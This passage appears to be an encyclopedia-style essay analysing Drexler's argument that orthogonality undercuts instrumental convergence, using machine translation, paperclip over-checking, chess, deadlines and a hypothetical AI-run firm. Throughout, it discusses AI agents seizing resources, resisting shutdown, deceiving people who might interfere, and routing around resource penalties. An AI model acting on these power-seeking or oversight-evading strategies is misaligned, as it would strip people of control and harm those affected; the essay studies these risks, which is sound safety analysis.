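# Drexler's argument that the orthogonality thesis undercuts the generality of instrumental convergence

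## Drexler's argument and his example of machine translation

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are two claims about the goals of intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both their standard form, and together they underlie much of the argument that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm even if nobody built it to. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people have concluded too much from the two theses. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then it can also serve small, short-lived goals, and a system with such a goal has little use for survival, wealth or power. Drexler makes this argument in Section 19, "The orthogonality thesis undercuts the generality of instrumental convergence", which takes up about five of the report's roughly two hundred pages.

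### Bostrom's two theses and the AI-services model

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that a system could in principle have more or less any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His examples are machines whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi indefinitely, or to make as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The more important qualification is "in principle". Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns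 what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent machine some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise treats it as a claim about which agents can exist, where an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to bring about outcomes.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve a final goal. Bostrom argues that certain subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, give the analogy of drivers who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom, who builds on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, discusses five such subgoals.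 Self-preservation lets an agent continue working for its goal. It will do so only if it still has that goal, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, a subgoal called "goal-content integrity". Cognitive enhancement improves its decisions. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. The fifth subgoal is resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal once technology is mature. Bostrom also allows for exceptions here. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that would use many resources to expand may not gain enough to justify doing so.

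Drexler's AI-services model, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), describes how general AI could arrive. Rohin Shah's (2019) summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that performs a task with limits on the result it has to deliver, the resources it may use and the time it may take. Drexler describes many task-focused systems instead of one self-improving agent that can do everything. Some of these systems develop new services by consulting users, proposing designs, and then building, testing and monitoring the result. Generality lies in this open-ended capacity for development, and no single component needs to have all of it. An online translator, for instance, does not have to contain the machinery for developing translators. The model includes agents as one kind of product among others, and Drexler concedes that there is "no bright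 line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Drexler circulated the text as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Those discussions commonly equated advanced AI with a single powerful agent that pursues its goal across the long-run future. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he and Bostrom both worked, published the text in January 2019. In Section 19, Drexler calls Bostrom's arguments "carefully qualified" but says that others have sometimes misconstrued their scope and inferred a drive for survival and power from high intelligence alone, whatever the system is for. He points out that Bostrom's claim covers a "wide range" of final goals, not all of them, and that Bostrom's subsequent discussion assumes an agent whose goals concern the future.

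The misreading does have some basis in Bostrom's text, though. Just before the formal statement of 2012, Bostrom introduces the thesis more loosely, as a claim about "almost any intelligent agent" and "almost any final goal".

### The argument step by step

Drexler does not number his steps. In order, they are:

1. Any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, more or less.
2. Some final goals are bounded: they concern only a limited outcome within a limited time.
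3. So a system with any level of intelligence can have a bounded goal.
4. The convergent subgoals pay only for goals of indefinite scope and duration.
5. So some highly intelligent systems have no use for the convergent subgoals.
6. Practical tasks are bounded, or people can make them so. Systems with no use for the convergent subgoals could therefore supply comprehensive services.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, the inference to bounded goals in step 3 holds, because a claim about all goals covers bounded ones. Anyone who accepts that a superintelligent machine might care only about paperclips has no obvious reason to deny that it might have a goal that ends on Friday.

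The argument depends mostly on step 4. Pursuing a convergent subgoal, such as gathering resources or guarding against shutdown, takes effort now and brings a benefit later. Let *d* be the delay before the benefit begins, and *T* the time after which nothing can affect whether the agent has achieved its goal. If *d* is greater than *T*, the benefit comes too late and the effort is wasted. This is why Drexler writes that longer-term subgoals would bring no net benefit in a bounded task and would waste resources. Shah adds a necessary exception for subgoals that help with the task before the bound arrives. The exception could be large, because a task that lasts a year leaves time for many subgoals that help within a week. Knowing that a task has an end is therefore not enough to show that an agent has no reason to pursue convergent subgoals.

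Drexler also relies on the pressures of development. Designing a machine well for one job removes what the job does not need, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers who score an AI system on resource use as well as quality will tend to remove off-task modelling and planning. They can penalise the use of computing power as heavily as they like, whatever it costs on the market. The delay argument is about whether the subgoals would be worthwhile for a system that could pursue them, whereas the argument from development is about whether the system would be able to plan for them at all. Drexler expects development to remove this capacity when the objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalises both resource use and side effects, which he regards as natural conditions for a service.

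Steps 1 to 5 support the modest conclusion that instrumental convergence is not universal. High intelligence alone does not give a system reason to seek survival or power; that depends on its goals. This is compatible with Bostrom's formal statement, and a careful defender of convergence can accept it. It still matters, because some arguments that AI is dangerous need convergence to hold for more than just many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the fear of AI systems disempowering humanity in the pursuit of power rests on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough.

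Step 6 concludes that people can get what they want from AI without building systems that have reason to seek power. Reasoning about orthogonality cannot establish this, because it depends on what work people want done and how far they can divide it up. Drexler sketches a division in which providing a service and developing the system that provides it are separate bounded tasks, both of which have to finish without undue cost or delay. He also considers each of the supporting tasks bounded: asking users what they need, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality, pooling data and carrying out upgrades. He finds it hard to name a human goal, short of explicitly optimising the whole world, that some other arrangement would serve more readily. He does not suggest that the pursuit of power would end, since human organisations or agents that use the services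 could still seek resources and influence as intensely as before.

Step 6 also changes the subject. Steps 2 to 5 are about bounded goals, which are final goals of the system itself, while step 6 is about bounded tasks, which are jobs that somebody gives to a system with limits on scope, duration and resources. A human translator who agrees to translate a one-page letter has a bounded task, but also has broader goals, such as paying the rent and building a career. Drexler tends to mention tasks and goals together, as when Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI systems for military use as agents "pursuing bounded tasks with bounded goals". His answer to the human comparison is that people acquired their broader goals through evolution under competition and through individual experience, whereas an AI system can learn human-like skills without acquiring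 human-like goals. That is a good reason to think a capable system could have bounded goals, but it does not establish that a particular way of training systems on bounded tasks will produce them.

### Intelligent systems that are not agents

Section 19 contains another argument, which does not need the orthogonality thesis. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents, and the 2014 wording that Drexler quotes limits it to "situated" agents, meaning those placed in a world where they can act. Drexler says that many intelligent systems are not agents of this kind, such as systems that prove theorems, translate books or carry out a series of design optimisations. Instrumental convergence does not apply to them, however large their tasks. Even a situated agent may not fit the usual model of rational action in pursuit of broad goals, and Drexler mentions the fast, intuitive part of human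 decision-making, which psychologists call System 1.

A critic might reply that any competent system is an agent in a formal sense, but Drexler argues in Section 6 of the report that the formal conditions are too easy to meet for this to prove much. The conditions come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. A system meets the conditions if it never does anything, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and therefore cannot contradict itself. A translation program may count as a utility maximiser on these terms, but it does not follow that it will seek to survive.

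Drexler has since put more weight on this line of thought. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler 2025) presents orthogonality as the possibility of high intelligence with no autonomous goals.

### What the translation example proves

Drexler's example in Section 19 is Google's neural machine translation system, which Google's researchers described in 2016. They had trained it on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and its quality approached that of average human translators. Drexler describes such a system as a function of type string → string. It takes in a sequence of characters and returns a sequence of characters in another language, which ends the episode. He points out that the scope of the task does not depend on how much intelligence is applied to it.

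Section 21 of the report extends the example to knowledge. A translator of novels needs to understand human motives and cultural references, and a translator of chemistry textbooks needs to know chemistry, so developers have a strong incentive to build in more knowledge of the world. Drexler saw the beginnings of this in the systems of the time. Google's researchers trained a single model on twelve language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), no more than a model for one pair, and it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Inside Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning clustered together across languages. A later design, which divided the work among many specialised sub-networks, reached 137 billion parameters. The task stayed the same throughout without a formal definition of translation, because the training data, the objective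 and the limits on resources defined it implicitly.

Drexler imagines this development ending in a translator that knows everything about the world and human beings but still only turns one string into another. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, his review of the report, agrees that such a program would be just a translation app and would not want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating. The example convincingly answers the worry that a system's behaviour can have firm limits only if its knowledge does.

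The translation example is much weaker as evidence about agents with bounded goals, which is how Section 19 uses it. Drexler writes there that the system "has no goal beyond translating a given sentence". In the 2018 talk, he uses the same kind of system as his model of superintelligence without agency: "Is that an agent? I think not." The talk's description is better, because a translator does not compare courses of action in the world and has no means of acquiring a factory or resisting shutdown. It would return the same text whether an observer described its goal as translating this one sentence or as spreading good translations through the universe for ever. The fact that it doesn't seek resources is therefore no evidence about how a bounded goal would affect an agent that could acquire them. Steps 4 and 5 need evidence from a system that makes plans, has such means available, and doesn't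 use them because its goal will soon be complete. Section 19 does not work through such a case. It mentions a self-driving car, which comes closer because it plans and acts, but only in passing.

The string-to-string form does not make a system harmless either, because a program that writes plans has the same form. In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why being bounded would prevent a service that plans a cure for cancer from producing a plan that involved human extinction and the deception of anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the convergent subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the service. He felt that this made the problem easier to address, but could not really explain why. A translation is correct because of its relation to the source text, and later events cannot make it more correct, whereas a plan is good because of what happens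 when somebody carries it out. A search for the best plan is therefore a search through ways of changing the world.

As Drexler says, it is an open question how many tasks resemble translation in this respect. Alexander doubts that thinking can always be separated so neatly from acting. People think partly by choosing what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and AI systems that do the same might outperform those that do not. A translator allowed to search a library for the meaning of an obscure term already chooses among actions, if only small ones. People would also want an agent for some jobs, and *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists these among the topics Drexler has not said much about.

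The strong conclusion therefore depends on three assumptions that neither the orthogonality thesis nor the translation example establishes. The first is that limited goals require only limited means. Drexler himself reports a remark by Marvin Minsky about chess that casts doubt on this, and Bostrom includes counting grains of sand, a task that can be finished, among the goals that could give an agent reason to acquire resources without limit. The second is that a system made of limited parts is itself limited, although Drexler expects a system of services to drift toward the convergent subgoals without any part planning it, a tendency he calls a tropism. The third is that training a system to perform a limited task gives it limited goals, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape.

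## The chess player and the million paperclips

Section 19 itself contains a counterexample to the first of these assumptions, that limited goals require only limited means. Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal is limited to one game, but chess has too many positions for any computer to examine them all, so a player with more hardware can look further ahead and find better moves. A goal of playing the best possible game also sets no level at which the play is good enough.

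Drexler presents the instrumental convergence thesis as a generalisation of Minsky's remark, so he clearly does not believe that giving a goal a narrow subject limits the means used to pursue it. His argument needs goals that are limited in other ways. One obvious limit is a definite quantity, but Bostrom gives an example in which that does not limit the means either.

### Checking the paperclips

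An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for all the matter it can get. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that asking for exactly one million instead may not help, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has made them. It may have miscounted, or its memories of making them may be false. If it cares only about the probability that the million paperclips exist, another check is always better than stopping, and more machinery allows better checks. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on the book, applies the same reasoning to only ten paperclips.

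According to *Instrumental Convergence*, an agent has reason to use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one joule more. The article's most modest example is an agent that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible. If one plan gives a probability of 0.999... that the button stays pressed, another plan can add another nine by using up the mass and energy of one more star.

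Whether the paperclip AI has reason to continue depends on the penalty it assigns to extra checking. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the AI subtracts any penalty from the probability of success. It has made its paperclips and assigns a probability of 0.999999 to having done so. Another round of checking would raise this to 0.9999999. The table compares this with a hard task, in which more resources would raise the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.9.

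| Case | Gain in probability | Cost of the extra resources | Net gain | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, free resources | 0.0000009 | 0 | 0.0000009 | Continues |
| Paperclips, small cost | 0.0000009 | 0.00001 | −0.0000091 | Stops |
| Hard task, same small cost | 0.7 | 0.00001 | 0.69999 | Continues |

In the second row, the resources used for checking are worth about eleven times the gain. No better method of checking could justify using that much, because the AI is already so sure of success that it could gain at most 0.000001. Even if checking used far less, the AI would eventually stop. If each round adds another nine to the probability, each gain is a tenth of the one before. If each round used resources worth 0.000000001, the AI would carry out three more rounds and then stop. It would check endlessly only if the resources had no other value to it, or if the value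 of the resources used per round fell as fast as the gains.

For an AI that cares only about paperclips, however, using resources may well have no cost. People stop counting because they have other things to do, whereas this AI has nothing else to do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent does not want, so any claim about an agent's costs is a claim about its desires. Gallow uses this against people who assume that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources at little cost, but it applies equally to anyone who assumes that the cost would be high. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine may be indifferent to the resources it uses, and its designers have to give it a reason to economise.

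### Hard tasks and the Riemann hypothesis

The third row of the table is more worrying than the million paperclips. Over-checking is a strange way for an AI to cause a disaster, because the AI has already done the work and has almost nothing left to gain. On a hard task, extra resources could make the difference between failure and success, and the small penalty that stopped the checking would have to be 70,000 times larger to matter.

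The standard example of a hard task in this debate is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts Bostrom's version, in which an AI that has to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Writers on AI often credit Minsky with the same idea, although the conversation Drexler recalls was about chess.

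On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Williams notes that it could be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The mathematicians declared full confidence and stopped checking, but an AI of the kind Bostrom describes would have had reason to write another checker to reduce the remaining chance of error.

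The episode shows that the task did not need anything like a solar system's worth of computing. But it is a very weak test of Bostrom's claim, which concerns an agent that has the proof as its final goal and can seize resources for it. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the result to a person's judicious and patient prompting of an unreleased model. Alpöge chose the problem, steered much of the work and decided when it was finished. Claude's help in finding a proof under these conditions is little evidence of what a more independent system would do if it were stuck and could take over a data centre.

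Yudkowsky did treat the proof as a warning about AI capability. He argues, in a reaction reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI. If he is right, systems that could act on Minsky's remark may arrive sooner, but that isn't evidence about whether they would act on it.

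### Drexler's answer: limits and prices

Drexler would reply that these imaginary machines lack the limits and penalties that any sensible developer would include. Under the limited objectives he proposes for services, distant or long-term effects add nothing to the score, so the system gains nothing by pursuing them. It also gains nothing by avoiding them, so the objective must penalise resource use and side effects too. Drexler argues in Section 8 of his report that stronger optimisation then makes a system safer, because a better optimiser reduces those penalties further. Searching for a perverse plan also takes computation, so penalising computation discourages harmful plans in general, including ones nobody has thought of.

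This answer is better than the third row of the table suggests, because a sensible penalty would rise with the amount of computing used. Suppose that an ordinary attempt at the hard task uses one unit of computing and has a 0.2 chance of success, while seizing a million units would raise the chance to 0.9. With a penalty of 0.0001 per unit, the ordinary attempt is worth 0.1999. The expansion incurs a penalty of 100 and is worth about −99. Any penalty above roughly 0.0000007 per unit would make the expansion worse than the ordinary attempt. Because taking over the world's computers uses so much more computing than ordinary work, developers can choose from a wide range of penalties, even when the task is hard.

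But a penalty on resource use restrains a system only in its use of the resources the penalty covers. If the developer penalises only computing time on the company's own servers, the system can use computers it breaks into, or the labour of people it persuades to help, without penalty. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. In Section 18, Drexler imagines a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit from a bet on falling share prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. That objective is open-ended, and Drexler offers it as a warning about what not to build, but a limited objective that left the same actions unpenalised would have the same weakness. Stronger optimisation helps if the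 penalties cover everything that matters, but otherwise it makes the system better at finding what they leave out.

The case for convergence in *Instrumental Convergence* leaves room for Drexler's answer. The article says an agent would probably acquire only the minimum resources for its task if it had both a penalty for its impact on the world and goals it could satisfy within a bounded region of space and time, with bounded effort. Most possible goals lack these properties, so engineers have to build them in, and if they fail, the agent will seek resources in the ordinary way. Drexler thinks much the same properties come naturally to services. Both sides therefore agree that such an agent is possible but disagree about how much work it takes to get one. The answer depends partly on whether training produces the goal that developers intended, which arithmetic about an agent's goals cannot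 settle.

### What a deadline does

Drexler's other limit is time. A deadline removes the value of anything an agent would gain after it, but not of resources the agent can seize and use beforehand. An AI that has to finish its paperclips by midnight still has reason at noon to take control of a factory if it can do so in ten minutes. A more capable agent can acquire resources faster, which shortens the delay *d* in the delay argument while the time *T* stays the same. The range of subgoals worth pursuing before the deadline therefore grows with intelligence, even for a fixed task.

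Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The hurry alone seems to remove any need to improve its own mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and doing any of this would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The example works well for the agent's behavior before the delivery. One reply, made in an online forum, is that the agent might fetch the milk first and then convert the earth into computers to confirm that it had fetched it. Telling the agent to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes avoids this, because once the time is up it has either succeeded or failed.

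The reply is right about the difference, but the deadline does not remove the agent's doubt. After ten minutes the agent may still be unsure whether it delivered milk or only imagined doing so, though it can no longer correct a mistake. If the instruction was "as soon as possible", a late delivery is still better than none, so finding an error is useful as long as the agent can correct it.

A time limit also needs a limit on quantity. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday has a strong reason to build factories on Monday. The forum reply therefore recommends limiting both, and argues that even a repeated goal, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year, could be fairly safe. Seizing the earth to recount this year's paperclips might provoke human resistance or an unforeseen geological disaster, and the risk of that disrupting next year's production is greater than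 the risk that this year's paperclips were miscounted. This argument is plausible for an agent that people could defeat, but much less reassuring for one that could be confident of winning, which is the kind Bostrom had in mind.

Minsky's chess player has no deadline and no penalty for using resources, yet real chess programs play far better than any human and do not try to acquire hardware. They choose only among legal moves, so a program can use all its computing power to look for the strongest move and never evaluate hacking the opponent's computer as an option. Limiting an agent's actions in this way works however ambitious its goal is. It is easy to do in chess, where the rules specify every legal move in advance. Developers cannot list every acceptable action for a system that has to run experiments or negotiate a contract, and each general-purpose tool they give it adds options they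 have not examined.

### How much convergence the case for danger needs

The chess player and the paperclip maker show that acquiring resources could be useful for a limited goal. Saying that an agent with that goal would actually try to acquire them is a further claim. Gallow finds both claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence and denies that the second follows from the first. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail.

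To test the second claim, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks which choices they would tend to favour. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. This shows that some agents have no use for power, as Drexler says, but not how common they are. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The bias towards leaving less to chance resembles the motive of Bostrom's over-checking AI. But a bias here means only that an option is more likely than it would be if the agent picked at random, which is much weaker than a drive to consume the solar system. Developers also do not draw goals at random, and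 Gallow grants that training for a task may make a desire to perform it more likely.

Thorstad thinks the argument for danger rests on the strong version of the thesis, called "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". On this version, many intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. Thorstad attributes this to other things people value, such as fairness and the welfare of others, as well as to their poor chances of success.

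A common defence of the strong claim is that AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree, but argues that a system which valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without being a threat. The defence works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that capable systems would misunderstand people so badly, and reports that the language model GPT-4o, when asked to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since a model can describe the right behaviour without having goals that would lead to it.

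A more formal defence rests on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Roughly, if one state of the world leaves an agent at least as many possible futures as another, most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping the larger set of futures open. Shutdown leaves only one future, in which the agent stays shut down, so most assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that "most" here refers to what the agent would prefer if someone swapped the rewards around. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will choose to shut down, even though it would choose otherwise after most swaps. This matters for Drexler because an agent that prefers to stop when its work is done is still possible, however unusual it may be among the possible reward assignments.

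Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe just by adding a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown. Even an agent that resisted shutdown would not necessarily try to disempower anyone.

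These objections show that the leading arguments have not established the strong claim, but not that the claim is false. They also do not support the assumption that limited goals require only limited means. Thorstad's reluctant bank robber has values that compete with money, whereas Bostrom's paperclip AI has no competing values. If the AI also cared about leaving people alone, it would have reason to stop checking, and it would then make little difference whether it wanted a million paperclips or a billion.

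## A company run by AI services

Drexler's argument also relies on the assumption that a system made of limited parts is itself limited. Companies are a good test of this because people already build them out of limited jobs, yet companies outlive their founders, accumulate money and buy their rivals.

Suppose a firm makes hearing aids, and AI services do its research, planning, purchasing and management. Drexler argues in Section 19 that people could divide all this work into tasks of limited scope and duration. The table applies his scheme to the firm.

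| Work | Task for one service | The task ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Design a microphone that uses 10% less power | The design passes its tests or the budget runs out |
| Planning | Propose next quarter's production | The proposal is ready |
| Purchasing | Buy 40,000 batteries below a set price | The batteries arrive |
| Management | Assign this week's jobs to the other services | Every job has a service |
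| Choosing services | Compare three purchasing systems on last year's orders | The comparison is ready |
| Monitoring | Check a sample of March's orders for errors | The sample is complete |
| Upgrading | Install a tested new version of the purchasing system | The new version is running |

None of these services needs a goal that concerns what happens to the firm next year. The purchasing service does not improve itself, because developing a better one is a separate task with its own budget and end point. The firm can still operate for decades, since each finished task leads to another.

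### Drift without a plan

Drexler accepts that a system like this would tend to do what the convergent subgoals describe. He calls this unplanned drift tropism, a term from biology for directional growth, such as a plant's growth towards light. In the firm, the drift arises from local incentives, and Drexler finds such an incentive for each of Bostrom's five subgoals.

Self-preservation comes from the way people choose software. The firm replaces a purchasing service that crashes or ruins the accounts, and keeps one that saves money. After some years, the services still in use are ones that keep themselves running, even if none of them has reasoned about its own survival.

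The firm also has to protect its software from tampering, which resembles goal-content integrity. But Drexler points out that security services are largely separate from the services they protect, and allow those services to be upgraded or replaced. An agent guarding its own goals would try to prevent such changes.

Competition leads the firm to pursue cognitive enhancement and technological perfection. The firm buys better AI when it becomes available, and has to improve its microphones because other manufacturers are improving theirs. Drexler says this huge effort consists of many loosely connected research tasks, each of which ends.

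Services acquire resources mostly by being useful, or through what Drexler calls "disservices such as theft or fraud". Suppose two purchasing services start with equal shares of the work, and each quarter the firm shifts work towards the one that saves more, increasing the ratio between their shares by 10%. After six years, or 24 quarters, the ratio is 1.1 to the power of 24, or about 9.8, and the better service does about 91% of the purchasing, although neither service tried to expand. If nobody checks how the better service saved money, the result is the same whether it found efficient suppliers or deceived them.

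Drexler denies that this kind of drift amounts to a will. People can usefully talk as if an economy or an ecosystem had a will, but that doesn't make it an agent. He also rejects the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue the convergent subgoals. He considers this circular, because the system would already have to be an agent with goals to do so for that reason.

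Drexler is right about this. Shah adds that even a group of perfectly rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, and that much of game theory is about the strange results. But people could still turn the firm into an agent for reasons of their own.

The distinction may also matter little to those the firm harms. If the firm buys up the batteries that hospitals need, the hospitals go without them whether or not any system planned it. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the firm drifted into hoarding batteries because of its incentives, a tax on hoarding should reduce it. An agent that wanted the batteries would look for a way around the tax and might hide what it was doing.

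Even so, a firm without a will of its own could resist correction. One service may be assigned to reduce the tax bill, and would find the loophole as a routine task, while another may be assigned to lobby against new regulations. Drexler acknowledged a related danger in a 2023 update to his report, writing that Darwinian pressures encourage agent-like tendencies and that AI can evolve quickly. He still expected systems with diffuse, limited goals to fail more gently than a single powerful agent. This is plausible if people notice the harm in time to change the incentives, but less so if the services act much faster than regulators can.

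### The chief executive

Somebody also has to decide what the firm should aim at. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations with Drexler, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that competition will push people out of this decision. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the firm has no reason to keep the chief executive. The services then merge into one system that makes and carries out decisions, and somebody may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

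The money-maximising system that Drexler warns about is similar. It has access to other AI services and the internet, so it could delegate manipulation and sabotage. Each service might have a limited task, and the danger would come from the objective of the system directing them. Drexler notes that separating developers, training systems and agents gives people ways to control them. He adds that people can remove these separations, and that being able to control a system does not prevent accidents or abuse.

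Shah doubted that chief executives would disappear so quickly. He expected people to keep making nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped to solve problems such as cancer and global poverty. He compared this to using a navigation app, where the driver almost always follows the directions but checks that they don't lead onto a closed road. Ngo replied that the AI would then be acting on its own while a person stood ready to stop it, with the AI in the role of today's chief executive and people in the role of the board. Shah answered that people have significantly more control over today's chief executives than they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal. That is true, but less reassuring if the board cannot judge the plans it approves, as Ngo's argument assumes.

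A service that directs the others could be dangerous even if nobody gave it the goal of maximising profit. Ngo argues that combining services to perform new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, and that training a system to do this would probably take arbitrarily long episodes. An episode is the period of activity that developers score during training. They can score a purchasing service when the batteries arrive, but they might have to wait years to score a service that manages the firm's expansion into another country. If such a service had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this directing service into limited services too. If so, they disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

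Shah suggested dividing the work between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor, which then carries out the next step. Each has a limited task, but together they can take on long projects. Shah at first claimed that the combination would have no convergent subgoals, but he withdrew this claim in reply to Wei Dai's example of a plan to cure cancer.

The hearing-aid firm has the same problem. Its planning service might run for an hour, produce a ten-year plan to buy every competitor, and stop. Resources the firm acquires in the first year can then help it carry out the plan over the next nine. Limiting how long each service runs therefore does not limit how far ahead the firm pursues a goal.

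Shah still saw an advantage in the division, because people can read the plan before anyone carries it out. But Wei Dai had already pointed out, when giving the cancer example, that somebody in a hurry to build a powerful system could skip making plans readable to people and have the planner write directly for other machines. The firm's safety would then depend on people insisting on readable plans even when this put them at a disadvantage.

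### Whether anyone would keep the firm divided

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that could run the firm's whole research programme would need much of the planning ability that people worry about in agents, while a hundred narrow services would need constant coordination.

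Ngo also argues that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his comments, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he often revised. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Developers could let training find its own division of labour, but the resulting parts might have no task that people could identify. If such parts still counted as services, Ngo says, so would each lobe of the human brain, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. The brain is a good counterexample to the assumption that a system made of limited parts must itself be limited. Drexler therefore needs to make the much stronger assumption that the parts have known tasks and connections that people can inspect.

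Drexler replied to the general point in emails that Shah published with his permission. He argued that some mechanism must combine the different abilities inside an opaque agent, and that the same mechanism should work for services that are easier to inspect. He also expected few direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry, traffic planning and ancient Greek. Shah thought that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, a single integrated system would do better at any particular task than a collection of services. About two years later, Shah added that he expected collections of services to perform the most complex tasks of the day. Single systems would gradually replace them, while people built new collections for even more complex tasks.

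Wei Dai thought that the safety of Drexler's model might require a general reasoner. One useful service would predict how disruptive a new technology will be. Developers would have few past cases to train it on, and a narrow system could easily miss unprecedented consequences. A general reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, and the world would then no longer fit Drexler's model.

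Some people might also want an agent because of the power it would give them. Drexler argues that agents offer no compelling value, since services could do the same work. Wei Dai answered that many people would find it compelling to have a chance to take over the world before others had prepared their defences. Shah suspected that Drexler would deny that an agent offers this chance, because it would not be much more capable than the services already in use. But Drexler's report discusses at length how to prepare special defences against such agents, and Wei Dai pointed out that these would be unnecessary if the agents were no more capable than people equipped with services.

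Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In his 2023 update, he wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex than services. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer. His model is therefore more convincing as advice about how to build AI than as a forecast.

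### Tasks that take a day or longer

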